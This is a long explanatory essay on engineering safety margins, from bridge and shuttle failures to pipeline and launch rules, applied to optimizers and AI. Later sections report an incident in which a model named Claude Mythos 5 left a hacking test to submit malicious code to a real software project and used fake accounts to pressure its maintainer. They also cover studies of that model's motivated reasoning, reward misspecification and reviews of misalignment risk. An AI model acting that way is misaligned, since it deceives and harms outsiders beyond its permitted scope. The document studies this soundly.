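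In 2007 a contractor was resurfacing the deck with a concrete that crews had to mix on site and lay within an hour. For most of the earlier pours, the crew had kept its sand and gravel on the ramps. On 23 July it put six 24-ton loads on the truss itself, after the foreman had asked a state inspector, who showed no concern. The truss held, and on 1 August the crew put eight loads on it, this time centred over one of the weak pairs of joints. The state's transportation department later estimated that the piles weighed about four times the design load for a lane. The contractor told the NTSB that its deadlines were tight and that the state had refused its requests to close more lanes and to mix concrete at a nearby plant.

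Crews had already removed about 250,000 pounds of old concrete from the centre span, so construction added only about 330,000 pounds overall. Concentrating the weight did more harm than spreading it across the span would have.

Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that the plates at these joints had already bowed. Inspectors who noticed the bowing thought it dated from construction, as some of the engineers at Quebec had done a century earlier. Inspectors were mainly looking for rust and cracks, and the NTSB concluded that neither had caused the collapse.

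### A safety factor of three

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings were meant to seal. Engineers had found partly eroded O-rings after several earlier flights. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident by the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, describes how officials had persuaded themselves that the erosion was acceptable. On one earlier flight, it had reached a third of the ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

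NASA managers claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings because the rings had eroded only a third as far as it would take to make them fail. Feynman called this a strange use of the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three carries its expected load without damage, and the extra strength allows for heavier loads and hidden flaws. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The designers had not meant the O-rings to erode, so the erosion was evidence that they did not understand the joint.

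The ratio of existing damage to fatal damage can be useful if engineers know how fast the damage grows. Airlines fly aircraft with small cracks because tests show how fast they grow, and inspectors check the cracks again before they become dangerous. NASA had nothing comparable for the O-rings. Its formula for erosion was a curve fitted to data, and Feynman noted that some measurements were twice the predicted value and others half.

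That spread makes the safety factor of three hard to interpret. Suppose erosion is typically a third of the radius and varies lognormally. If a factor of two is one standard deviation, gas would cut through about 1 in 18 eroded rings. If it is two standard deviations, gas would cut through about 1 in 1,300.

Neither figure accounts for temperature. The air was 36 degrees Fahrenheit at launch, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The joint opened slightly at ignition, and cold rubber springs back slowly, so the ring could fail to close the gap even without erosion. The booster manufacturer's engineers had advised against launching in such cold, but their managers overruled them. The commission found that all four earlier flights with joints at 63 degrees or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer flights. In the discussion before the launch, people had mostly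 compared the damaged flights with each other, which hid the pattern.

Earlier successes were also weak evidence of safety. Feynman reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. If the engineers were right, the 24 missions before Challenger's last still had a 79 per cent chance of all returning safely. Feynman also found that the criteria for approving flights had gradually become less strict, because officials often took one safe flight as an argument for accepting the same risk again. An optimizer would make the same mistake if it learned only whether each shuttle came back, and not what condition the seals were in.

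### The pull towards the boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offers a general explanation of how organisations use up a margin without setting out to, as the contractor in Minneapolis and NASA's managers did. He pictures an organisation's daily work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries, which mark where the organisation goes bankrupt, where its staff have more work than they can manage, and where an accident may happen. Managers cut costs to move the work away from bankruptcy, and staff find easier methods to move it away from overload. Both pressures tend to move it towards the accident boundary. People constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and keep those that save money or effort.

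People notice high costs and long hours every week, but they may not find the accident boundary until they cross it. Backup protections make the boundary harder to see, because when one lapses, the others still prevent an accident and the lapse has no visible effect. Rasmussen argued that disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal resulted from gradual migration toward this boundary rather than from chance combinations of independent errors. He expected safety campaigns to work only while managers kept them up, and thought people might adapt to a wider margin by using it, as drivers did with better brakes. He preferred to show people where the boundary was and let them practise recovering near it.

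The model explains why a margin may erode without anyone deciding to reduce it, but it doesn't predict how fast. It is also easy to fit to an accident afterwards. Commercial flying became much safer over several decades in which airlines were under strong pressure to cut costs, so this erosion is not inevitable.

Cost pressure applies directly to a program whose objective includes cost. The program can calculate which change saves the most, so it does not need random variations to find savings. Workload affects it differently, because a program does not tire and gains nothing from an easier method if its score ignores its own effort. But its operators usually limit its time and computing power, and a program with a deadline may skip checks that its score does not reward. Its human reviewers still tire, and if it produces ten times as many designs, they have ten times as much to read and a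 stronger reason to approve designs unread.

David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, describes a related pattern as the law of stretched systems. Under this law, every system operates at its capacity, and people use any improvement to get more output or a faster pace. In one of his examples, from the 1991 Gulf War, US forces had equipment intended to reduce the strain on its operators, but commanders used it to demand more of them.

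Whether a machine uses better information to lower risk or to increase output depends on the target that people set. Suppose one program has to move 1,000 tonnes a day over a bridge at the lowest possible risk, and another has to move as many tonnes as it can without exceeding a fixed failure probability. With a better forecast of the load, the first program lowers the risk and the second moves more tonnes. If the owner raises the first program's daily target every year, the result is much the same as with the second.

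A system can increase its output without having a poor safety record. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes how the driverless taxi company Waymo started in sunny Phoenix suburbs with new roads in a grid, then used what it learned there to drive in harder conditions. By June 2026 its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. This comparison with human drivers does not measure how much of the improvement Waymo used to drive on harder roads. The cars might have had even fewer crashes if they had stayed in the suburbs.

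### When past data stop describing the future

The load on a structure can also change without anyone in charge of it deciding to change it. Engineers who design a levee from 50 years of river records usually assume that future floods will follow the same probability distribution as past ones. Statisticians call a process stationary if its distribution doesn't change over time. In a non-stationary process the distribution changes, so old data become less and less useful for predicting the future.

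In "Stationarity Is Dead", a 2008 article in *Science*, the hydrologist Christopher Milly and six colleagues argued that water planners should stop relying on stationarity, the assumption that rainfall and river flows vary within a fixed range, because climate change was altering both too much. Dams, drainage and paved cities had already made many rivers non-stationary.

Suppose the largest flow each year averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 30, and follows the Gumbel curve. A levee for the "100-year flood", the flow with a 1 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year, must hold 194 units. If floods of every size then grow by the same percentage, the levee protects much less well:

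| Change in floods | Chance of overtopping in a year | Chance over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 39% |
| 10% larger | 2.1% | 66% |
| 20% larger | 3.9% | 87% |

Using only the river's own records, engineers would need about 70 years of data from before the change and another 70 from after it to distinguish a 10 per cent rise in the average from ordinary variation by two standard errors. An optimizer would face the same limit unless it had other evidence, such as climate physics or measurements from many rivers.

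Some hydrologists, including Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis, defended the old assumption of stationarity. They replied in 2014 that it is "immortal" and that engineers can drop it only if they can predict how the distribution will change. Otherwise, they argued, engineers should use a stationary model that allows for more uncertainty. Francesco Serinaldi and Chris Kilsby warned in 2015 that fitting a trend to a short record can make estimates of rare floods even less certain. A designer who cannot predict the change may need a larger margin than one who can, so these objections do not justify keeping the old levee height.

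Official methods differ in whether they allow for changing conditions. Under Bulletin 17C, the US federal guidelines for estimating floods, analysts still fit a single unchanging distribution, although they are supposed to look for signs of change. The US weather agency NOAA also assumed an unchanging distribution in Atlas 14, its reference for heavy rainfall. It planned to include past trends in one volume of the successor, Atlas 15, and climate projections in another. English designers used to add a flat 20 per cent to river flows, and now use allowances that vary by region and by how far ahead they are planning.

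Australia's national guidelines, revised in 2024, tie the allowance to warming:

adjusted rainfall = design rainfall × (1 + a)^ΔT

ΔT is the warming in degrees Celsius, and a is 0.08 for storms lasting a day or longer and 0.15 for those of an hour or less. Two degrees of warming therefore adds about 17 per cent to long storms and 32 per cent to short ones. The allowance works like a partial safety factor for a load that nobody has measured yet.

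Designers can also leave room to respond to changing conditions. For example, they can give a levee foundations wide enough for a higher wall and build the wall only if it is needed. London's long-term plan for the Thames estuary takes this approach. Engineers monitor sea level and other indicators and adjust the dates of future upgrades based on what they find.

### Noticing sooner and trimming closer

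For steady change, the reserve that a designer needs depends on how quickly people can notice the change and act on it:

reserve for change = rate of change × (time to notice + time to respond)

Suppose the load on the beam grows by 2 kN a year. If engineers check it every ten years and need two years to strengthen the floor, they must keep up to 24 kN of margin for growth. An optimizer with load sensors might notice the growth within a month. Strengthening the floor would still take two years, so the optimizer would need about 4.2 kN of margin. It could keep nearly 20 kN less than the engineers with no greater risk from gradual growth.

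A program could have helped in Minneapolis too. The plates' thicknesses were on the drawings, so a program could have checked all 112 joints before the state thickened the deck, or before the crew ordered its gravel. Noticing the danger on the last afternoon would have been much less useful. The materials were in place by about 2:30 and the bridge fell at about 6:05, which left enough time to close the road but far too little to add steel.

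The same speed lets an optimizer keep a system closer to its limit. Suppose it lets the tenants use the 20 kN it has freed. With checks every ten years, much of the reserve for growth went unused in most years and could cover a crowded party or a bad weld. An optimizer that adjusts the permitted load every month removes this accidental protection, much as the design program removed the extra strength of the stock beam. It also allows more load after a quiet month, although a quiet month is little evidence about rare events.

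An optimizer can also make its own data out of date. Suppose a routing program sends lorries over the bridges with the most spare capacity. It identified those bridges using data from years when few lorries crossed them, but its advice now increases that traffic. If many companies use similar programs, their lorries may also arrive together. Ten loads that each have a standard deviation of 10 kN have a combined standard deviation of about 32 kN if they are independent, but 100 kN if they rise and fall together. A bridge designed for independent loads can therefore be unsafe when the loads rise together, even if the average load stays the same.

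Protection can also increase what people stand to lose. People build houses behind a new levee because the land seems safe, so a flood that overtops the levee does more damage. Population growth near a pipeline similarly raises the harm from a rupture.

Faster detection justifies a smaller margin against gradual, measurable change, but the margin for sudden loads has to stay in place even when none has occurred for a long time. If the optimizer's own decisions alter the load, its operators need to take new measurements after each large change, because the old ones no longer describe the current system.

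### A margin that depends on limited capability

AI developers currently rely on a margin that their own work tends to reduce. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in its previous report. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without people noticing.

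METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

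In structural terms, the load is the harm a misaligned model could attempt, and the strength is what safeguards and human supervisors could stop. METR mainly judged that the load was still light. The I-35W bridge was similar in 1967, when its thin plates were adequate for a lighter deck and less traffic. If a model becomes more capable and the safeguards stay the same, the margin shrinks.

Developers increase this load on purpose when they make models more useful, because many useful abilities, such as planning, writing software and working for long periods without help, would also make a misaligned model more dangerous. People also tend to give a more capable model more access and check less of its work, as the law of stretched systems would suggest. Skorburg thinks AI agents' reliability, which lags far behind their capability, provides another temporary protection, but expects that gap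 to close as well.

The remaining margin is also becoming harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, although it judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Such tests are like a scale that stops at 200 kN. When the needle reaches the end, the engineer knows that the load is at least 200 kN but not how much more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

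METR's second review that month, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerned the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The beam formula roughly applies here. Anthropic's report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's first review appeared 14 weeks later. The margin has to cover the growth in capability during that time, plus any further growth while developers build stronger safeguards. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over months. Anthropic says one limitation of its own argument is that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models become larger. Frequent testing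 would help less with such a jump than with steady growth.

The margin does not have to disappear as models become more capable. Better safeguards help preserve it, and better evidence about a model's aims would give developers a reason for confidence that does not depend on the model being weak. More capable models may help produce both. But developers need these improvements before they put the more capable model into use, just as the I-35W bridge needed thicker plates before workers thickened its deck.

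## How should an optimizer treat people its model leaves out?

A program that thins a floor beam increases the risk to bystanders on the floor below. How the program treats them depends on what information it has about them and on whether harm to them lowers its score. A more capable program will probably have more information, but the score still depends on the objective its owner chose.

### Missing, ignored or misjudged

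An optimizer can leave bystanders out in three ways:

1. The model does not contain them. The program has records of the tenants above the beam, for example, but nobody entered the nursery in the room underneath.
2. The model contains them, but the objective gives them no weight. The program predicts how many children will be in the nursery at every hour but counts only the owner's losses.
3. The objective gives them weight, but the program misjudges the harm. It counts every injury but assumes that everyone would hear the beam crack and leave in time.

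Better prediction can correct a mistaken belief about who would escape, and it can bring the nursery into the model. But this protects the children only if the objective also includes their safety, and better prediction can't fix an objective that leaves it out.

The earlier cost calculation illustrates this. A collapse would cost €1 million, and the cheapest design overall had a failure probability of about 1 in 34,000. Suppose that €900,000 of the loss would fall on the people below, and that the owner would pay only the other €100,000. A program that minimizes the owner's costs then chooses a weaker beam:

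| Losses that the program counts | Failure probability, original scatter | Failure probability, scatter halved |
|---|---|---|
| All €1,000,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 1 in 89,000 |
| The owner's €100,000 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 8,000 |

With the original scatter, the weaker beam saves about €70 in construction and raises the expected losses to the people below by about €260. Better data make these people safer too, but only because a collapse also costs the owner something. In both columns, the beam above them is about 11 times as likely to fail as it would be if the program counted their losses. A law that made the owner pay the whole €1 million would remove this difference without changing the program.

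### What happens to the things an objective omits

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in 2014 that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can change, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and the result may be very bad if people care about one of them. The optimizer will give up any amount of an omitted variable for the slightest gain in its score. For example, a routing program that counts only delivery times would send a thousand lorries a night past a hospital to save one second on each trip. However, omitted variables that have no connection with the score can stay where they are.

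*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of this. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes, and the robot improves its score step by step for as long as it can.

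Their illustration is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers reward the program only for revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each:

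| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Program's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best overall | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The total first rises from 16 to 20, as the program's designers want, then falls back to 16 while the score keeps rising. The program gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score by the last 1 per cent, from 14 to 14.14. A weaker optimizer that stopped at a score of 10 would have served the designers best.

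Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. On the website that value is zero, so the loss is modest. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss can grow without limit. For every level of total value, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If this condition holds, optimizing any objective that omits an attribute will eventually push total value below any given level, as long as the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If it fails, at least one incomplete objective avoids this result.

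Two attributes are enough to show the difference. Let x be an owner's gain and y the neighbours' gain, both measured from the present, and let limited resources keep x + y at or below zero. Suppose the total value is:

U = −e^(−x) − e^(−y)

Each further gain adds less value than the one before, and each further loss subtracts more. The present state, where x and y are both zero, has a value of −2, the best possible. A program that maximizes only the owner's x drives the neighbours' y to its floor. If the floor is −3, the value falls to about −20, and if it is −5, to about −148. If the value were x + y, the condition would fail, because each unit taken from the neighbours would give the owner a unit worth just as much, and the total would stay at zero however far the program went.

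The theorem describes where complete optimization ends, not how soon the harm begins. It also assumes fixed resources, whereas a capable system might find ways to produce more of everything. Its relevance to bystanders is also limited, because U measures what the person giving the orders values. An owner who cares nothing for the neighbours loses nothing when y falls. The result gives a reason to protect neighbours only if someone has decided to include their welfare in U.

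Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways a person can benefit from a robot with an incomplete objective. The robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, which researchers have tried to achieve by penalizing side effects. Or people can revise the objective at regular intervals so that it always names the attributes for which a little more of the resource is worth most. On the website, these are revenue and engagement at the start. When all four values reach 5, they are equally worth raising, so the designers should stop. If the designers next check when the values are 7 and 1, they have lost the entire gain. The guarantee therefore requires the robot to change the world slowly relative to how quickly people react, much as the margin for a growing load depends on how soon engineers check it. It also assumes that the robot never wastes resources. Without that assumption, the only safe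 choice in the model is to switch the robot off immediately.

Later work extended the concern to trained systems. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that if a program may choose any policy, including random mixtures, almost any two objectives leave room for a change that improves one and worsens the other. The main exceptions are pairs that rank all policies in the same order. The proof shows that such changes exist, but a given program may never find one. In the same year, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested whether more capable programs find more of them. In one simulation, a program controlled some of the cars near a motorway junction and was rewarded for average speed, as a stand-in for short journeys. A larger program got more reward by blocking cars that were trying to join, so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving, even though its model included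 the waiting drivers.

### Pipes that get thicker near houses

Some engineering rules protect bystanders by counting them. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), which regulates US gas pipelines, requires a larger margin where more people live nearby. The idea dates from an industry code of 1955, according to PHMSA's *pipeline safety class location change requirements* (2026). Operators look at a strip extending 220 yards on either side of the pipe and count the buildings that people occupy along each mile. The count puts the land in one of four classes, and each class has a design factor F, which limits the pressure P:

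P = (2 × S × t ÷ D) × F × E × T

This is the formula in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. S is the steel's yield stress, t is the wall thickness and D is the pipe's diameter. E and T correct for seam type and heat, and both can be 1. The part in brackets is the pressure at which the pipe would begin to yield, so F is the share of that pressure that operators may use. eCFR lists values of F from 0.72 down to 0.40.

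Take a pipe 30 inches across, with a wall 0.375 inches thick and steel that yields at 52,000 pounds per square inch (psi). It would begin to yield at a pressure of 1,300 psi:

| Class | People nearby | Design factor | Highest pressure (psi) | Wall needed for 936 psi (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 buildings or fewer | 0.72 | 936 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 11 to 45 buildings | 0.60 | 780 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 46 or more, or a busy place such as a playground close by | 0.50 | 650 | 0.540 |
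| 4 | Mostly buildings of four or more storeys | 0.40 | 520 | 0.675 |

The safety factor against yielding is 1 ÷ F, so it rises from about 1.4 in open country to 2.5 in a city centre. The steel and the gas are the same in both places, so the extra margin reflects only the harm a rupture could do. An optimizer that estimated the load and strength perfectly would still have to take that harm into account.

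People often build houses near a pipe that is already in the ground. PHMSA says the operator could traditionally respond by lowering the pressure, installing stronger or thicker pipe, or testing the old pipe at a higher pressure. According to PHMSA's *2026 Class Change Rule Overview*, operators have had a fourth option since 16 March 2026 for land that moves from Class 1 or 2 to Class 3. They may keep the old pressure, up to a design factor of 0.72, if they inspect the pipe more closely.

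The rule excludes pipes with bare steel, wrinkled bends or certain old seams, and pipes that have leaked or ruptured because of cracks. Within 24 months, the operator must assess the pipe, repair defects, verify records of its material, and meet requirements for valves that limit how much gas escapes in a rupture. The operator must also continue patrols and leak surveys for as long as it uses the option, which it loses if the body of the pipe leaks or ruptures in service. PHMSA expects the change to save $461 million a year after the cost of the extra work. In the example, the operator can keep a 0.375-inch wall where a new pipeline at the same pressure would need 0.540 inches, or 44 per cent more.

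This is an official case of information replacing a margin. Inspection devices that travel inside the pipe can find lost metal, which reduces uncertainty about the pipe's strength. But the margin in Class 3 was larger partly because more people live nearby, and inspection does not reduce their number. If the number of buildings rises from 10 to 46 and each is equally exposed, the chance of a rupture has to fall by nearly four-fifths to keep the expected harm the same. Inspection might achieve that for ruptures caused by corrosion, but it is less likely to for those caused by excavators, which may hit the pipe between inspections and probably do so more often where people are building houses.

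PHMSA's evidence comes from special permits that have allowed more than 45 operators to use a similar approach over two decades. None of the pipe under these permits has failed. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of pipe and the number of years involved. For example, a record of 10,000 mile-years without a failure would be statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 failures per 10,000 mile-years.

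### Rockets and empty land

Extra metal is a much bigger drawback on a rocket than on a pipeline, because every kilogram of structure reduces the cargo the rocket can carry. Rockets have thin structural margins as a result, and they fail far more often than pipes or buildings. Launch operators therefore protect the public mainly by keeping people away and by ending the flight of any rocket that goes off course.

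The US Federal Aviation Administration caps the remaining risk. Under section 450.101 of its 2020 launch rules, a commercial launch may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties among the public, where a casualty is a death or serious injury. Each member of the public may face a risk of at most 1 in a million per launch. People working on other operations at or near the launch site may face up to 1 in 100,000.

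Under the collective limit, reliability and distance from people can substitute for each other. If a new rocket has a 1 in 20 chance of failing, a failure may cause at most 0.002 casualties on average, or one casualty per 500 failures. A rocket ten times as reliable could fly where a failure would do ten times as much harm. The individual limit restricts this substitution. If only one person lived within reach of the debris, the collective limit alone would allow that person a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times the individual limit.

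Both limits apply to each launch separately. A person near a site with 100 launches a year could face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year even if every launch complied. A program that picks the route with the greatest payload would tend to choose one with a risk close to the limit. Because of the optimizer's curse, that route is also likely to be riskier than estimated.

### Accepting a risk and imposing one

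Passengers on American commercial space flights must give written consent after learning of the risks. People who live near the launch site don't give this consent, and many ethicists, including Hansson, think this matters even where the danger is equal. In 2003 Hansson proposed that everyone has a right not to have others expose them to risk, unless strong enough reasons override it. Applied without exceptions, this right would forbid driving, so he allows a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person at risk. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gains from being free to drive.

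On this view, the people below the beam would have a complaint if the owner kept the whole saving, and a weaker one if cheaper construction lowered their rent. Hansson and Hélène Hermansson later suggested analysing a risk by asking who decides on it, who benefits from it and who bears it. A climber may do all three, but when a program thins the beam, the owner decides and benefits, while other people would bear much of the harm.

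Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that every society has to let some people endanger others, and that adding up gains and losses prevents the most harm for the money. Suppose a city can afford only one of two projects. The first would remove a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for each of 10 people, preventing 0.01 expected deaths. The second would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk for each of 2,000 people, preventing 0.02. Cost-benefit analysis favours the second, although each of the 10 people has a much stronger claim to help than any of the 2,000. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the policy with the highest average welfare, which here would be the second project.

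If a city makes thousands of decisions this way, most people may benefit overall, provided that different people lose each time. But housing near hazardous sites is often cheap, so the same poorer residents may bear one risk after another. Cost-benefit analysts commonly ask only whether the winners could compensate the losers, without requiring them to pay. Actual payments would answer part of Hansson's objection, though no payment can make up for a death.

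A highly capable optimizer sharpens this disagreement. Suppose a project will kill one person in a town of 10,000. If nobody can tell who it will be, each resident faces a risk of 1 in 10,000 and might reasonably accept it for a share of the benefits. If an optimizer could predict the victim, the same project would mean near-certain death for a known person. Most people would treat these cases differently, but a program that counts only expected deaths would treat them alike, because the expected number is one in both.

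The two positions can still agree on much of a design. An objective that gives weight to bystanders encourages the program to reduce their risk even when it is already below the legal limit. A cap on the risk to each person stops the program from exposing a few people to high risk for small gains to many. The launch rules contain such a cap, but they don't reward an operator for reducing risk below it.

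### A test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence on whether knowing about bystanders is enough to protect them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well models could break into a practice computer network. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went far outside the exercise, submitting malicious code to a software project and creating fake accounts to pressure one of the project's maintainers into accepting the code. The maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

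AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic uses in its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) still counts nine of 43 runs in which models went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), an article on an AI-incident website, adds that the instructions had mistakenly forbidden the intended way into the network. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

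Mythos 5 had often described the maintainer as part of the simulation. If this was just a factual mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run with simulated websites. When the model was about to submit the code, they added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider to the summary of its earlier work. With about four pieces, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every replay they observed, even with all 16.

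In these replays the model had information about the maintainer, but this did not change its behaviour. An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. That 12 per cent failure rate would still be far too high for a limit that protects outsiders.

Anthropic's replays suggest that a reminder about real people has more effect before an attack starts than after. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays from early points in the run. The rate fell to 13 per cent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when the edited record showed that the developers were real. Anthropic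 suggests that a kind of "momentum" may explain this. The early edit changed the model's reasoning as well as its information, so it does not show that the facts alone would have been enough.

Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the model's reasoning, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, the model treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although people who use such assistants keep these files too. They think the model was probably using "motivated reasoning" to complete its task, though they lack the training data to confirm it. An ordinary margin for random error gives little protection against this because, as with the models that assigned refugees to cities, the errors tend towards whatever improves the score.

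To find out how common such behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clear target, and recorded how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Attempts on an outsider | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
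| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 held back mainly because an attack looked too difficult, so a more capable model with the same priorities might go ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning described the results it was getting as fabricated.

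Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, both here and in Anthropic's replays of the original run, where they began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of cases. They were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from giving outsiders more weight and how much came from recognizing tests better.

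AISI has since stopped giving models internet access in such tests until it has stronger controls. Launch operators similarly clear the area around a rocket. This approach protects outsiders whether or not the model gives weight to their interests. It suits tests better than everyday use, because much of the work people want AI agents to do involves contact with strangers.

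## Can an optimizer allow for the chance that its own model is wrong?

Clearing the area around a rocket protects people even if someone has miscalculated the rocket's reliability. Decision theory recommends the action with the highest expected value, or expected utility, and a defender of that rule may doubt that a good enough optimizer would need such protection. An ideal maximizer would assign a probability to every overload, bad weld and faulty formula, and weigh them all against the cost of steel. This calculation would give the right reserve, so adding a fixed safety factor would only waste steel.

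This is true of an ideal maximizer, almost by definition. But a real program has to estimate its probabilities, and the hardest to estimate is the probability that its own model is badly wrong. The fixed term for model error in the beam formula covers a strength estimate that is 15 per cent out, but not a calculation that leaves out the wind.

### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

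Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is a sound argument, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a program calculates that a beam has a one in a million chance of failing. Suppose also that the program's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being badly wrong, and that the beam would then have a 1 per cent chance of failing. The possibility of a bad model adds 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. The designer could try to lower this in several ways:

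| Change | Total risk (per million) |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Calculated failure chance falls to one in a billion | 10 |
| Chance that the model is badly wrong halves | 6 |
| Failure chance with a bad model falls from 1% to 0.1% | 2 |

Making the beam a thousand times safer according to the model barely helps. Checking the model helps more, as does adding a reserve that works even when the model is wrong.

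Ord and colleagues give the example of an argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. They assume a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, which raises the total to just over one in a million. This correction matters most for very small probabilities. The Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings is about 70 failures in a million, and another 10 would not change it much. But if the chance of a bad model were 1 in 100, the correction would add 100 in a million, more than the target itself.

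Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error that can undermine a careful argument: errors in the theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Simple slips are common too. Even though lives depend on drug doses, hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of them wrong.

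Physicists estimated a risk of less than 2 in a billion per year that a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would mean a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be there to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in the safety argument did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

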